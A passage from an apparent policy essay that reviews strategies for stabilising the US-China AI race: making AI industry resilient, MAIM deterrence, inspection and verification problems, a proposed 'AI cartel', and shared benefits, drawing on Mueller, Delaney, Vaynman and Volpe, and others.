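A country can also make its AI projects harder to disable by protecting them better, spreading them out and keeping spare capacity. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base a strategy on this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can survive whatever course the AI race takes. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

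One part of their plan, a more resilient industry, lowers q for anyone thinking of attacking the United States. The other part, better defences against a rival's AI, lowers V for the United States itself, so it has less reason to attack if it falls behind. Mazarr proposes something similar, along with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects.

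Protection is expensive, has to be in place before an attack, and may achieve little if an attacker can find one weak point. Mueller also expects private companies to resist measures that make their work less efficient. Building the protection may also provoke an attack. In the example, an attack is worthwhile while q is 50% but not once it has fallen to 25%, so a rival that sees protection being built has a reason to strike before it is finished, much as Israel had a reason to bomb Iraq's reactor before it started running.

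Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. Delaney concludes that MAIM's supporters should want data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity. People who prefer an American race to superintelligence should want the reverse. Those who mainly fear escalation have a harder choice, since weak protection invites an attack but strong protection may make a rival more desperate.

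#### Verification

Inspections could show that nobody is making a secret bid for superintelligence. Delaney thinks a MAIM standoff can't last without them, because a country that suspects a rival of cheating will be tempted to cheat first. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the last chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume, think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look almost the same, so inspectors would need to see algorithms, data and how the country used them, and would learn military and commercial secrets as they did so. Inspectors at a nuclear power station, by contrast, find out little about a country's other forces.

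This problem occurs in the last row of the table, where inspections reassure China but also reveal the weakest points of American AI projects, and China still attacks. Coe and Vaynman described the same problem with inspections in Iraq.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones, for instance by requiring distinct hardware or safety procedures. They would give up on limiting AI itself. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. Separating the systems would make some weapons easier to observe, but it would do less to reassure a country that fears a civilian company will build a superintelligence that a government could later turn to military use.

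#### Shared benefits

A rival that benefits from another country's AI has less to fear from that country's success. Mueller mentions joint development and technology exchanges between American and Chinese firms. He expects such rewards to work best when they are continuous and stop if the other side misbehaves, since a one-time reward gives the rival no reason for restraint afterwards. However, sharing technology may also improve the rival's ability to attack.

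Shared dangers may make cooperation easier too. A RAND model of the race suggests that countries will have reason to speed up until they can coordinate based on a common understanding of the risks. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that conditions for cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI could arise when a model of the race includes accumulating risks such as misuse and loss of control. Fearon thinks the United States and China have a common interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, though he expects the technology's many peaceful uses to make controls very difficult.

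In late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The agreement may lower the chance that a crisis over AI ends in an accidental launch, but it does not stop either country from sabotaging the other's data centres.
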